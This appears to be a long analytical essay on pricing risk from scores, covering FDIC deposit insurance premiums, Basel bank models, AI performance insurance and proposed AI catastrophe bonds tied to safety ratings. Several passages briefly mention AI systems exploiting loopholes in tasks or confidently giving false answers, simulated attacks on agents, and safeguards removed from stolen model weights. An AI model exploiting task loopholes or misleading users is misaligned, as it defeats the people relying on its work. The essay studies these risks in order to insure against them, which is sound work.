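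The FCA wrote to banks again in August 2025 and was more positive. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA follow up letter outlining developments and concerns about sustainability-linked loans market* (2025) reports that the FCA found targets more closely tied to borrowers' business than before. The FCA (2025) also suggested that removing badly designed loans might reduce volumes in the near term. Some concerns about incentives remained. More than half of the loans are credit lines for financially strong companies, according to GTR's *FCA hails ‘maturing’ market for sustainability-linked loans*, and the penalty is usually smallest on these loans.

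Enel has since stopped issuing new linked debt. PV Tech's *Enel issues US$4.5 billion bond, says it ‘no longer needs’ sustainability financing* (2025) reports that the company sold $4.5 billion of ordinary bonds in September 2025 and announced that it no longer needed finance tied to specific sustainability targets. By then 73% of its energy mix was renewable. GlobalCapital's *SLB market seeks fresh momentum as it faces life without Enel* reports that bankers still thought linked bonds suited companies midway through such a transition. Linked loans also remain available. In 2026 HCR Law was explaining them to small and medium-sized businesses, which the FCA had found slow to take them up.

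Bonds that Enel sold in February 2025 required no more than 130 grams by the end of that year, and Enel reported 97. The company had missed an earlier target by 8% and then beat this one by 25%, which shows how hard it is to set a target two or three years ahead, even for a company that knows its own power stations well.

### Grams of carbon and safety scores

An AI lender would have a harder job, starting with the unit of measurement. Enel calculates its emissions from fuel meters and purchase records, and a second auditor with the same records should get nearly the same figure. A gram of carbon dioxide will also be the same amount in 2030 as it was in 2020. By contrast, the scale of the global AI index used in South Korea's contest changed within months of the August round.

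AI models also change faster than power stations. Enel's 30% fall in one year was unusually fast, but power stations run for decades, so a yearly certificate gives a fair picture of them. One certificate may set a loan's price for about 20 months, and an AI developer can replace its main model several times in that period. An AI loan would therefore need a new test at each major release.

Carbon is also easier to price because the harm grows roughly in proportion to the quantity emitted. A month of low emissions can offset a month of high ones, so a yearly average is a sensible basis for a small change in interest. But a single successful attack with an AI system could do more harm than a year of good average scores prevents. A loan that used only a sliding margin would raise the developer's interest rate by a few basis points for a fault that ought to delay the release.

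## Deposit insurance and bank capital: prices set from risk scores

Lenders and borrowers negotiate the discount on a sustainability-linked loan. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the US agency that repays depositors when a bank fails, can instead base the insurance premium it charges each bank on a long record of which banks failed and what their accounts looked like beforehand. It recalculates the premium every quarter. Some banks also use risk scores to calculate how much capital they need, but they produce those scores themselves, and researchers have compared them with what happened later.

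### From one premium to nine

For almost sixty years after the FDIC began insuring deposits in 1934, every bank paid the same rate, so safe banks helped pay for the risks that others took. After many banks failed in the 1980s, Congress told the agency to base rates on risk. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that began in 1993.

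The FDIC sorted banks into nine groups by their capital and their examiners' overall rating, from 1 (best) to 5. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or the FDIC lose anything. The rating is now called CAMELS, after capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Banks in the safest group paid 0.23% of their deposits a year for insurance, and banks in the riskiest group paid 0.31%.

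The FDIC ranked banks well by risk, but the differences in premiums were far too small. Of the banks that were, or would have been, in the safest group between 1985 and 2000, 0.77% failed within five years. In the riskiest group, 28.84% failed, 37 times the rate, but the premium for that group was only 35% higher. The FDIC deliberately kept the range narrow because it needed money from the healthy majority to rebuild its fund and feared that a premium matching the real risk could push a weak bank into failure.

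From 1996 the law barred the FDIC from charging well-capitalised, highly rated banks while its fund stood at 1.25% of insured deposits or more. About 95% of banks paid nothing for a decade. More than 1,100 new banks had insurance on $262 billion of deposits without ever having paid a premium. Congress lifted the ban in 2006, and the FDIC replaced the nine groups with four categories just before the financial crisis tested them:

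| Risk category | Premium, 2007–2008 | Failed within five years, 2007–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| I, safest quarter | 5 to 7 basis points | 0.51% |
| I, riskiest quarter | 5 to 7 basis points | 4.57% |
| II | 10 basis points | 4.82% |
| III | 28 basis points | 13.09% |
| IV | 43 basis points | 60.60% |

The riskiest banks in category I failed almost as often as those in category II but paid less.

### Pricing an invented bank

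Since 2016 the FDIC has used a single formula to set the price of deposit insurance for established small banks (Code of Federal Regulations, *Appendix A to Subpart A of Part 327*). Seven of the formula's eight measures come from the bank's accounts: capital, profit, bad loans, property it has taken over (mostly from borrowers who defaulted), deposits obtained through brokers, rapid growth and the mix of loans. The eighth is an average of the six component ratings that examiners give the bank.

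Suppose examiners rate a bank 3 for earnings and 2 for everything else. Capital and management each have a weight of 25%, asset quality 20% and the others 10% each, so the bank's weighted average is 2.1. The loan mix index multiplies each loan type's share of assets by the rate at which small banks have written off such loans, then adds the results. That rate is 4.50% for construction loans, 1.60% for business loans and 0.70% for home loans. If the bank has 10% of its assets in construction loans, 20% in business loans and 40% in home loans, its index is 0.45 + 0.32 + 0.28 = 1.05.

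The model multiplies all eight measures by their estimated weights and adds them to a constant. The result, Z, is the logarithm of the odds that the bank will fail within three years:

Z = ln(P / (1 − P))

where P is the probability of failure. If the invented bank's P is 1%, its Z is −4.595. The formula then converts Z to a yearly rate in basis points:

rate = 26.751 + 3.734 × Z = 26.751 − 17.158 = 9.6

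The FDIC applies the rate to the bank's average assets minus its capital. If the difference is $1 billion, the bank pays about $960,000 a year. The regulation gives these two constants as a worked example for a range of 3 to 30 basis points. The range for small banks is now 5 to 32, according to the Kansas City Fed (2026). Raising the whole scale by two basis points would increase the hypothetical bank's rate to 11.6 basis points, or $1.16 million a year.

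The examiners' overall rating also limits the premium. On the 3-to-30 scale, a bank rated 1 or 2 pays at most 16 basis points, and a bank rated 4 or 5 pays at least 16. If examiners downgraded the invented bank to 4, its premium would rise by at least two-thirds, however good its ratios were.

The next table compares the formula with the expected loss, assuming for illustration that a failure costs the FDIC 20% of the amount on which the bank pays premiums.

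| Chance of failure in three years | Rate from the formula | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3.6 basis points | 1.3 basis points |
| 1% | 9.6 basis points | 6.7 basis points |
| 5% | 15.8 basis points | 33 basis points |
| 20% | 21.6 basis points | 133 basis points |

Because the rate depends on the logarithm of the odds of failure, a bank ten times as likely to fail pays only about 8.6 basis points more. Safe banks still subsidize risky ones, though less than under the flat rate.

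The record of bank failures determines which banks pay more than others, but the average premium depends on how much money the FDIC wants to raise. The FDIC set the lowest and highest rates so that small banks together would pay about as much as under the schedule already planned. Its insurance fund reached $145.3 billion in June 2025, according to regreport.info's *2% designated reserve ratio continued for FDIC insurance fund* (2025). A year later the FDIC proposed cutting premiums by $4 billion a year, roughly a third of the total, according to Hill's *FDIC Calls For Narrower Resolution Plans, Assessment Cuts* (2026).

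Even small charges can change what banks do. In 2011 the FDIC began to charge premiums on nearly all of a bank's borrowing instead of just its domestic deposits. Garnett and colleagues cite a study from the Bank for International Settlements, which found that American banks then relied less on volatile wholesale funding, while US branches of foreign banks, which the change did not affect, did not. Other reforms took effect in the same period, so the premiums may not explain the whole shift. A bank can also change its funding more easily than a power company can replace its plants or an AI developer can make a dangerous model safe.

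### The failures behind the weights

The FDIC estimated the weights with a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. It took small banks' year-end accounts from 1985 to 2011 and recorded which banks failed in the following three years, up to 2014. It ran three regressions, each using every third year so that the periods within a regression did not overlap, and averaged the results. The data cover two banking crises. More than 500 banks failed in the second, according to *Rethinking the reserve ratio* (Mitchell and Kleinpaste, 2026).

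The model it replaced predicted whether examiners would downgrade a bank within a year. The FDIC used downgrades as a stand-in for failures because few banks had failed in the years before 2006. The model also left out the money that banks set aside for bad loans. Including it might have improved the predictions, but banks could then have cut their premiums by setting aside less.

The FDIC compared the two methods by their accuracy ratios, which measure how well a method ranks the banks that later failed above those that survived. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.

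| Forecast for the three years after | Method replaced in 2016 | Method adopted in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 2007 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 2008 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 2009 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The older method was least accurate in 2006, when a warning would have been most useful, and became accurate once the damage was visible in banks' accounts. The newer method's scores overstate its accuracy because the FDIC had estimated its weights partly from the failures used to test it. The ratio also measures only how well a method ranks banks by risk, so it would be the same if every estimated probability were ten times too low.

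Too few large banks had failed for the FDIC to run a regression of this kind, so its staff ranked large banks by risk as of the end of 2009, with those that had failed or needed major government support as the riskiest. They then looked for the measures that best predicted this ranking. With 2006 data, the new measures predicted it more than twice as well as the old ones, but the staff had again chosen them knowing the outcome. The resulting scorecard gives 30% of a bank's performance score to examiners' ratings, 50% to its ability to withstand losses on its assets and 20% to its ability to withstand a loss of funding. A separate score estimates how much a failure would cost.

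Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which failed in 2023, were large enough to come under this scorecard. Two of its funding measures suit a slow decline better than a sudden run. One treats "core" deposits as stable, a category that excludes uninsured fixed-term deposits but includes uninsured money in ordinary accounts, which customers can withdraw at once. The other compares a bank's liquid assets with the cash it might soon need, and counts only 10% of uninsured deposits towards that need. The Times Leader editorial *Americans rely on deposit insurance. Now is the time to fortify it* points out that the 2023 failures showed how quickly depositors can leave. The FDIC protected all depositors at the two banks and has been recovering the loss through a special charge on other banks, according to an FDIC memo. The accuracy ratios cover only small banks and forecasts up to 2011, so they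 don't show how well the scores worked in 2023.

### When banks score their own borrowers

Capital rules set the minimum share of their lending that banks must fund with their owners' money. Under the first international standard, Basel I, an ordinary company loan of €100 required €8 of capital, however risky the company was, so a bank could earn more by lending to riskier companies without needing more capital. Basel II, which took effect in 2007, let banks with approved models use their own estimate of each borrower's probability of default within a year, and a lower estimate reduced the capital they needed.

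In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used Germany's official credit register to check those estimates against actual defaults from 2008 to 2012. Of 1,603 banks, 45 had chosen the new approach, and they made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved their models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the capital requirement depended on the bank's estimate for some of its loans but not for others. The bank reported estimates for both.

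Many companies also borrowed from two of these banks at once. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default, so their figures should have been close. For the same company in the same year, the estimate was 22% to 29% lower where it affected the bank's capital requirement.

The banks underestimated risk most for the loans they described as safest. Behn and colleagues split the loans into four equal groups by stated default probability and worked out how much capital the rules would have required if banks had used the actual default rates:

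| Stated probability of default | Actual rate compared with the average stated | Capital per €100 unsecured, as stated | Capital using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 times | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

In total, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%. The safest-looking group accounts for €24.4 billion of that.

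The recession at the start of the period could explain some surprise defaults, but not why the same banks' estimates were about right or too high where they did not affect capital. Banks with less capital to spare gave lower estimates for the same company than better-capitalised banks did. In the smaller sample with interest data, banks also charged more on the loans they had reported as safer, which suggests they knew about the risk.

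Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. Estimates of default risk did not fall when an existing loan moved to the new rules. Banks underestimated the risk more in loans they made after the reform, where they may have ignored unfavourable information that never appears in a company's accounts. They also underestimated it more where the rules gave them more discretion. The approved models were slightly better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default, even though their probabilities were too low. Three other studies that Behn and colleagues cite confirm their findings in different settings.

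### Back-tests, floors and standard formulas

Regulators already required banks to back-test approved models every year, which means comparing their past estimates with actual defaults, and to adjust any model whose estimates did not match. The estimates were still too low in every year of the study.

A single bank sees few defaults among its safest loans. The safest-looking group in the German data contains about 59,500 yearly loan records. The stated probabilities imply about 36 defaults, but roughly 315 happened, a difference that chance can't explain. A bank with 200 such loans would expect 0.1 defaults in a year from its own estimate. At the true rate, it would have a 35% chance of seeing none. A supervisor that pools results from many banks can find an error that no single bank's back-test would reveal.

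The Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, added a stronger limit in 2017. A bank's capital requirement depends on its total risk-weighted assets, and the committee's output floor stops the bank's models from cutting that total below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. For a bank that made only unsecured company loans at the standard €8 per €100, the minimum would be €5.80. If all its loans belonged to the safest-looking German group, its requirement would rise from €1.90 to €5.80, close to the €6.10 that actual defaults justified. The committee also made banks use standard figures, instead of their own estimates, for the losses on defaulted loans to large companies.

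Once a bank's loans are safe enough to reach the floor, making them safer doesn't reduce the capital it needs. The bank may then prefer riskier loans that need the same capital and pay more interest, which was the complaint about Basel I. Behn and colleagues still think simpler rules with less discretion could work better. A lender to AI developers could likewise accept a developer's own risk estimate but limit how far that estimate could move the interest rate from the one based on a standard outside test.

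### Secret ratings and paid access

Because examiners' ratings are confidential, the FDIC restricts disclosure of the risk classifications that depend on them. Publishing a bad rating could start a run and cause the bank to fail. Confidentiality also makes it easier for a bank to be frank with its examiners. The formula for premiums is public, and the FDIC publishes a calculator that banks can use to estimate theirs.

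An AI evaluator has a different reason for secrecy, because a detailed account of how a safeguard fails can help attackers. But secrecy would remove the public scrutiny that defenders of sustainability-linked loans count on. The FDIC's arrangement suggests a compromise in which the lender publishes the pricing rule and overall results but keeps the details of each test private.

A bank that disputes its risk classification has 90 days to ask for a review, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2023). It must pay in the meantime, and the FDIC refunds any excess with interest. The bank cannot use this process to challenge the examiners' rating and must take that dispute to its main regulator. An AI loan could work similarly, with the borrower paying the higher margin at once and getting a refund if a second evaluator overturns the result.

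Examiners have a legal right to inspect banks and usually do so on site every 12 to 18 months, as STL.News' *Fed Eases Examination Rules for Community Banks* (2026) explains. To get better access, the FDIC proposed in June 2026 to cut a large bank's rate by up to one basis point if the bank took steps to share information that would help the agency deal with the bank's failure, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). The discount would be worth up to $10 million a year to a bank that pays premiums on $100 billion. The Times Leader editorial recommends delaying the access requirements until the FDIC improves its own security. It cites a breach at another bank regulator, after which several big banks stopped sharing information with that regulator. A lender could offer an AI developer a similar discount for giving evaluators deeper access, but the evaluators would then need security good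 enough to protect what they learned.

### Banks and AI developers compared

The US has about 4,500 banks and savings associations, according to Mondaq's *FDIC Issues Proposal On Bank Merger Transactions* (2026), and they have failed often enough for the FDIC to estimate eight weights. An AI funder has much less to work with:

| | US deposit insurance | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | About 4,500 now, and 6,191 at the end of 2015 | 12 in SaferAI's 2025 assessment of published safety frameworks |
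| Failures | More than 500 in the financial crisis, plus those of the earlier crisis | No catastrophe, and no agreed count of smaller failures |
| Length of record | Insurance since 1934, with model data from 1985 to 2014 | A few years of tests that keep changing |
| Size of loss | What the fund pays out, in dollars | Mostly harm to the public, with no agreed price |
| Power to inspect | Set by law | For a lender, only what the contract gives it |

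A regression cannot estimate weights without failures in its data, so an AI funder would need another way to turn scores into probabilities. It could predict a more common event, as the FDIC did with downgrades. But the FDIC's method had an accuracy ratio of only 0.35 for 2006, so this approach may perform poorly just before the first serious losses.

Even the meaning of the FDIC's inputs can change. Since November 2026, two bank regulators have limited examiners' formal criticism mainly to material financial risks and violations of law, according to National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026). If examiners also rate banks more leniently, a bank rated 2 next year may be riskier than one rated 2 when the FDIC estimated its weights.

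The German study's method can be used without any catastrophes to study. A lender could have two evaluators estimate how often the same model's safeguards fail, and let only one of the estimates affect the interest rate. If that estimate were regularly lower across many models, the lender would have evidence that its effect on the rate was distorting it. Both estimates could still be wrong about the real danger, because the two evaluators could miss the same problems.

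## Insurance and catastrophe bonds priced on AI safety assessments

Insurers already sell policies whose price depends on tests of an AI system, although they lack a long record of losses like the FDIC's record of bank failures. They do this by insuring narrow, frequent mistakes. Two proposals would use bonds to cover harm that ordinary insurers avoid, at a price that depends on how safe an assessor judges the developer to be.

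### Policies on error rates

Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, has covered the performance of AI models since 2018 under the name aiSure. Its first policy was for a model that detects fraud. A vendor might promise customers that such a model will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions, and Munich Re pays for the losses if the model falls short. Other versions cover a company's losses from its own AI, and lawsuits over discrimination.

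Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* explains that specialists use testing to estimate how likely a model is to fall short and how much a shortfall would cost, and that a more robust model gets a lower premium. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company first looks for weaknesses, such as unrepresentative training data, in how the developer builds, updates and monitors the model. It then uses the model's past performance to estimate the chance of future underperformance.

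A small difference in a model's accuracy can greatly change the insurer's expected loss. Suppose a policy pays $5 million if a model misses more than 100 of the next 10,000 frauds. If the model's true miss rate is 0.8%, it will exceed that limit by chance about 1.3% of the time, so the expected loss is $65,000. At a true rate of 0.9%, the chance is about 13% and the expected loss about $670,000. Reliably telling these two models apart would require testing them on tens of thousands of known frauds. A large payments company can supply that many, but nobody has a comparable sample of AI disasters.

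Generative AI is harder to insure because a question may have many good answers. Munich Re therefore wants to test the system on one specified task, with clearly limited inputs and an agreed definition of a false or harmful answer. Many vendors also build on another company's model, which may change without warning. If the model changes, Munich Re can pause the cover, move the threshold or adjust the fee. A sustainability-linked loan, by contrast, may keep the same margin for a year after each certificate.

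The policy pays when errors cross the threshold, whatever the cause. Michael Berger, who runs the business, described the claims so far in Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re’s Michael Berger* (2024). In one, a fraud model by chance received more difficult cases than it had in training. In another, the underlying data changed, the client's monitoring was slow to catch it, and the model's performance took a couple of months to recover. No claim had come from a mistake by the data scientists who built a model. An audit of the developer's working practices might have caught the slow monitoring, but it could not have predicted that the fraud model would receive more difficult cases.

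Mosaic, a Bermuda-based insurer, sells a version of this cover with a limit of 15 million euros or dollars. The policy pays when an AI system misses an agreed accuracy target, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* reports that the policy leaves outages, data breaches and negligent deployment to the customer's other policies.

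### Certificates and technical reviews

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, combines insurance with a certificate for AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, for instance by issuing refunds. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, safety and reliability, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. An outside auditor gathers evidence that the controls exist. AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of scenarios drawn from real incidents and decides whether to issue the certificate. It repeats the tests every quarter, according to Schellman (2026), the first auditor AIUC authorised.

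Eligibility for the insurance depends on AIUC-1 certification. In February 2026 the voice company ElevenLabs became the first customer to use a policy backed by AIUC-1, after its agents went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). AIUC, quoted in Reinsurance News, says it ties the cost and availability of cover directly to audit results, with better terms for safer systems.

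Armilla, a Canadian firm, writes AI liability policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* explains that its underwriters set prices using a technical review of each system and the firm's own risk data. The policies cover other people's losses from wrong answers, agents' mistakes, leaked data and damaged property, as well as some regulatory fines. They pay at most $25 million in total per customer and $5 million per model. Some policies also specify a performance measure. In one of Armilla's examples, an AI purchasing agent falls below the stated accuracy and sends orders to the wrong suppliers, and the policy pays the clients' claims.

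All three businesses advertise better terms for safer or more reliable systems, but their public descriptions include no scale for converting test results into premiums. Armilla's product page also lists no exclusions and refers customers to the wording of each policy. A bank can estimate its deposit insurance premium with the FDIC's calculator, but an AI company has to ask for a quote to find out how much fixing a fault would save, which weakens the incentive to fix it.

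Many companies also have AI cover without paying for it. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) cites a July 2026 AIUC report, which found that more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure is in ordinary policies that do not mention AI, and that insurers have largely not priced the risk. Some people in the industry called such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. But a company with this "silent" cover pays no more if its AI is unsafe, so it has little reason to buy a policy that requires tests.

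The law firm Fenwick reports that some insurers now state what AI coverage they provide, while others narrow it or exclude AI altogether. The Geneva Association, an insurance research group, describes insurers that add AI to existing policies but cap what they will pay for AI claims. Armilla (2026) announced that it raised its coverage limit to $25 million in January 2026 as exclusions spread.

None of these policies comes close to covering a disaster. The AIUC report estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage, 4,000 times Armilla's limit for one customer.

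### Catastrophe bonds for AI developers

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers use catastrophe bonds, which insurers have long used for hurricanes and earthquakes. A bond of this kind would work in four steps:

1. The developer sets up a special-purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that issues the bond.
2. Investors buy the bond, and the vehicle keeps their money in safe assets as collateral.
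3. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, much like an insurance premium.
4. If a defined AI catastrophe happens, the vehicle releases some or all of the collateral to pay for the damage, and the investors lose that money. If not, they get it back when the bond ends.

A large enough disaster could bankrupt an insurer. The main attraction of catastrophe bonds is that their collateral is set aside in advance, so it does not depend on anyone's solvency.

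Each developer's coupon would consist of a base rate and a surcharge set by a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of its safety practices. A developer with a better rating would pay less. The proposal starts from an expected loss of 2% of the collateral a year, a figure that nobody can yet check against experience. It then adds 4 to 6 times the expected loss to reward investors for taking a risk that they cannot measure well:

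2% + (4 × 2%) = 10%

2% + (6 × 2%) = 14%

If five large developers each paid about $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support from $357 million of collateral at 14% to $500 million at 10%. The proposal rounds this range to $350–500 million.

The catastrophe bond market usually defines the multiple differently, as the coupon (excluding what the collateral earns) divided by the expected loss. A multiple of 4 to 6 under that definition already includes the expected loss.

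| | Proposal's formula | Usual market definition |
|---|---|---|
| Coupon at a multiple of 4 | 10% | 8% |
| Coupon at a multiple of 6 | 14% | 12% |
| Collateral that $50 million a year supports | $357 million to $500 million | $417 million to $625 million |

The proposal's coupons are therefore multiples of 5 to 7 as the market calculates them. The proposal compares its own range with historical multiples of roughly 2 to 5, so its bonds would be more expensive relative to that history than they first appear. A high price would not be surprising for a new and poorly understood risk.

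The choice of formula matters less than the size of the bond. Even $625 million would cover only about 0.6% of a $100 billion disaster. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulators made coverage compulsory and investors gained confidence, but that would still cover at most 5% of such a disaster.

The surcharge would also be small at first. If a poor rating doubled a developer's premium, the developer would pay an extra $10 million, while AI Frontiers assumes that leading developers already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance. In a $5 billion market divided equally among five developers, each percentage point of surcharge would cost a developer $10 million, so the index could influence its decisions much more.

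An AI disaster would probably make AI shares fall just as holders of AI catastrophe bonds lost their collateral. Hurricane bonds mostly avoid this risk because a hurricane has little effect on share prices worldwide. The proposal suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but this costs money, and they may want a higher coupon to pay for it.

AI Frontiers argues that a failed sale would also be informative, because it would suggest the danger is greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might stay away for other reasons, such as distrusting the index or not understanding what would trigger a payout.

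### Triggers, and the World Bank's pandemic bonds

Of the three kinds of trigger the proposal considers, a court award of damages is the most accurate, but victims might wait years for it. A parametric trigger is faster because it pays as soon as a measurable event happens, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources. However, the event could happen without causing harm, or a disaster could occur that doesn't set off the trigger.

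An industry-wide trigger pays when total losses from AI pass a set level. Nobody has to prove whose system was responsible, but a careful developer's bond could pay out because of a rival's failure, so investors in that bond would have less reason to care how safely the developer works. The proposal relies on the index to restore some of the incentive for safety, since each developer would still pay its own surcharge. It also suggests a combined trigger, in which a technical failure moves the collateral into escrow and a court ruling on liability releases it.

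Measurable triggers can still be slow. The World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds in 2017 so that poor countries would get money quickly in an outbreak. The trigger depended on deaths, the outbreak's growth and its spread between countries, and the bonds could not pay until 12 weeks after an outbreak began. China reported the first Covid-19 cases at the end of December 2019, and the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020, but the trigger conditions were not met until the end of that month. The bonds and related derivatives then released about $196 million. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people without triggering the bonds, because too few of them died in a second country.

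Each condition protected investors from losing money over a small outbreak, but it also delayed or prevented help in a serious one. Investors in an AI bond would want similar conditions, such as a minimum amount of damage and proof that an AI system caused it. A cyberattack can do most of its damage in days, so money that arrived after 12 weeks could only pay for repairs and compensation.

### How investors would price an AI risk bond

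A separate proposal for "AI risk bonds" covers misbehaviour by today's systems, such as exploiting a loophole in a task or confidently giving false information. Before selling a bond, each developer would define the event that triggers a payout, on the grounds that no outsider can list in advance everything a system might do wrong. If that event happened, the investors' money would go directly to the victims.

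The proposal includes a mathematical model of the return that investors would demand. An investor has one unit of money and puts all of it into either a safe asset, which returns *r*, or the bond, which returns *R* if it isn't triggered and zero if it is. (A return of 1.04 means the investor gets the money back plus 4%.) The model represents the AI system's effect on the world as a number, *Z*, which is negative if the system does harm. The bond is triggered and pays victims if *Z* is at or below a threshold, *τ*.

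Investors do not know what *Z* will be, but they believe that it follows a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution, with mean *μ* and spread *s*. The chance of a payout to victims is then

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^((*μ* − *τ*)/*s*))

The investor dislikes risk, to a degree given by *a*, and values an amount of money *w* at 1 − e^(−*aw*). If the bond looks better than the safe asset, more investors buy it, which pushes its price up and its return down until the two are equally attractive:

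(1 − *p*)(1 − e^(−*aR*)) = 1 − e^(−*ar*)

Solving for *R* gives the return that the developer has to offer:

*R* = *r* + (1/*a*) × ln[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*e^(*ar*))]

If *p* is at least e^(−*ar*), no return is high enough and the bond will not sell.

The required return falls when *μ* rises, because if investors expect the system to do more good, the whole curve moves away from the threshold and a payout becomes less likely. The required return rises with *s* whenever the threshold lies below the mean, as it would for any system that people were willing to use. A wider curve has more of its area in both tails, but investors lose money only in the bad one. A developer can therefore borrow more cheaply by making its system easier to understand, even if the system is no better on average.

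The figures below apply the formula to invented values, with *a* = 2 and *r* = 1.04.

| Case | *μ* | *s* | *τ* | Chance of payout | Return above the safe asset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 2.5 | −10 | 1.8% | 6.9 points |
| Better expected effect | 1 | 2.5 | −10 | 1.2% | 4.5 points |
| Less uncertainty | 0 | 2 | −10 | 0.7% | 2.4 points |
| Trigger harder to reach | 0 | 2.5 | −12.5 | 0.7% | 2.4 points |

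The last row contradicts the proposal's prediction that investors will demand a higher return if a developer writes a trigger that is too lenient or too narrow. In the model, they accept a lower return because a trigger that is harder to reach makes them less likely to lose their money. The developer saves just as much by promising victims less as by reducing uncertainty about its system. Someone other than the investors, probably a regulator, would have to set a minimum standard for triggers.

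The benefit of disclosure also depends on what the developer discloses. The model changes *s* while keeping *μ* fixed, but real information can change both. If the disclosure that reduces *s* from 2.5 to 2 also lowers *μ* from 0 to −2, the chance of a payout goes back to 1.8% and the developer saves nothing. Worse news would raise its costs, so a developer that expected bad results would have a reason not to disclose them.

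The model gives little indication of how large the return would be in practice. At the starting point, the return is 3.4 points above the safe asset if *a* is 1, but 16.8 points above it if *a* is 3. It is this sensitive to *a* because the investor puts everything into one bond. Losing one bond would matter less to a fund that held many different ones.

The developer makes no decisions in the model either. The model shows that investors would charge less for a system they believe is safer, but it doesn't show that the saving would be large enough to make a developer spend more on safety. Because *μ* and *s* are investors' beliefs, a developer whose system only looked safer would save as much as one whose system was safer.

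The proposal relies on independent auditors to inform investors by certifying that a developer uses the best available methods to understand and manage its risks. It gives them this role because they cannot predict how an opaque system will behave when its own developers cannot. But elsewhere in the proposal, the auditor assesses *μ* and *s*, which together with the threshold determine the chance of a payout. A certificate of good practice would not include those numbers, so investors would have to estimate them using their own judgement.

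One objection to both kinds of bond is that a developer could set aside its own money instead. Ordinary insurance is efficient because one insurer covers many customers who are unlikely to have losses at the same time, but a fully collateralised bond for one developer shares no risk with other developers. The argument for a bond is that the money will be available even if a disaster ruins the developer or would have ruined an insurer. A trust fund paid for by the developer could also ensure this, but the developer would have to provide all the money at the start.

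### What could serve as the index

Nobody has yet built the Catastrophic Risk Index. AI Frontiers suggests that an industry group or standards body could combine the work of evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. Two existing sets of ratings show roughly what the index might look like.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. It uses material public by 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts gave grades from A to F in the areas they knew, and each decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades in each area and then averaged the six areas.

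The other set comes from Stelling and colleagues, who rated twelve companies' written safety frameworks. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, with firm commitments scoring higher than phrases such as "we may consider", and weighted risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance equally. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

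The next table compares the five companies that appear in both the institute's index and the framework ratings. The hypothetical surcharges rise linearly from zero for a perfect score (4.3 in the index and 100% in the ratings) to 4 percentage points for a score of zero.

| Company | AI Safety Index | Framework rating | Surcharge from the index | Surcharge from the framework rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
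| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 34% | 1.53 points | 2.64 points |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 33% | 1.88 points | 2.68 points |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 20% | 2.13 points | 3.20 points |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 21% | 2.77 points | 3.16 points |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 16% | 3.40 points | 3.36 points |

On $100 million of collateral, xAI would pay $1.87 million more a year than Anthropic under the index, but $720,000 more under the framework ratings. Meta would pay $640,000 more than Google DeepMind under the index, but $40,000 less under the framework ratings. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments, while Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion. Other ratings also count research and published test results.

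Framework ratings would be the easier of the two for a developer to improve without becoming safer. If xAI rewrote its framework to match its peers' best practices, its rating would rise from 16% to 54% and its surcharge would fall by $1.52 million a year. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results.

The institute's index is broader, but parts of it have little to do with the chance of a disaster. Information sharing counts as much as risk assessment, and a company can earn information-sharing credit by answering the institute's survey. The institute also cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. An insurer would need that information, since a thief with the weights could remove the safeguards.

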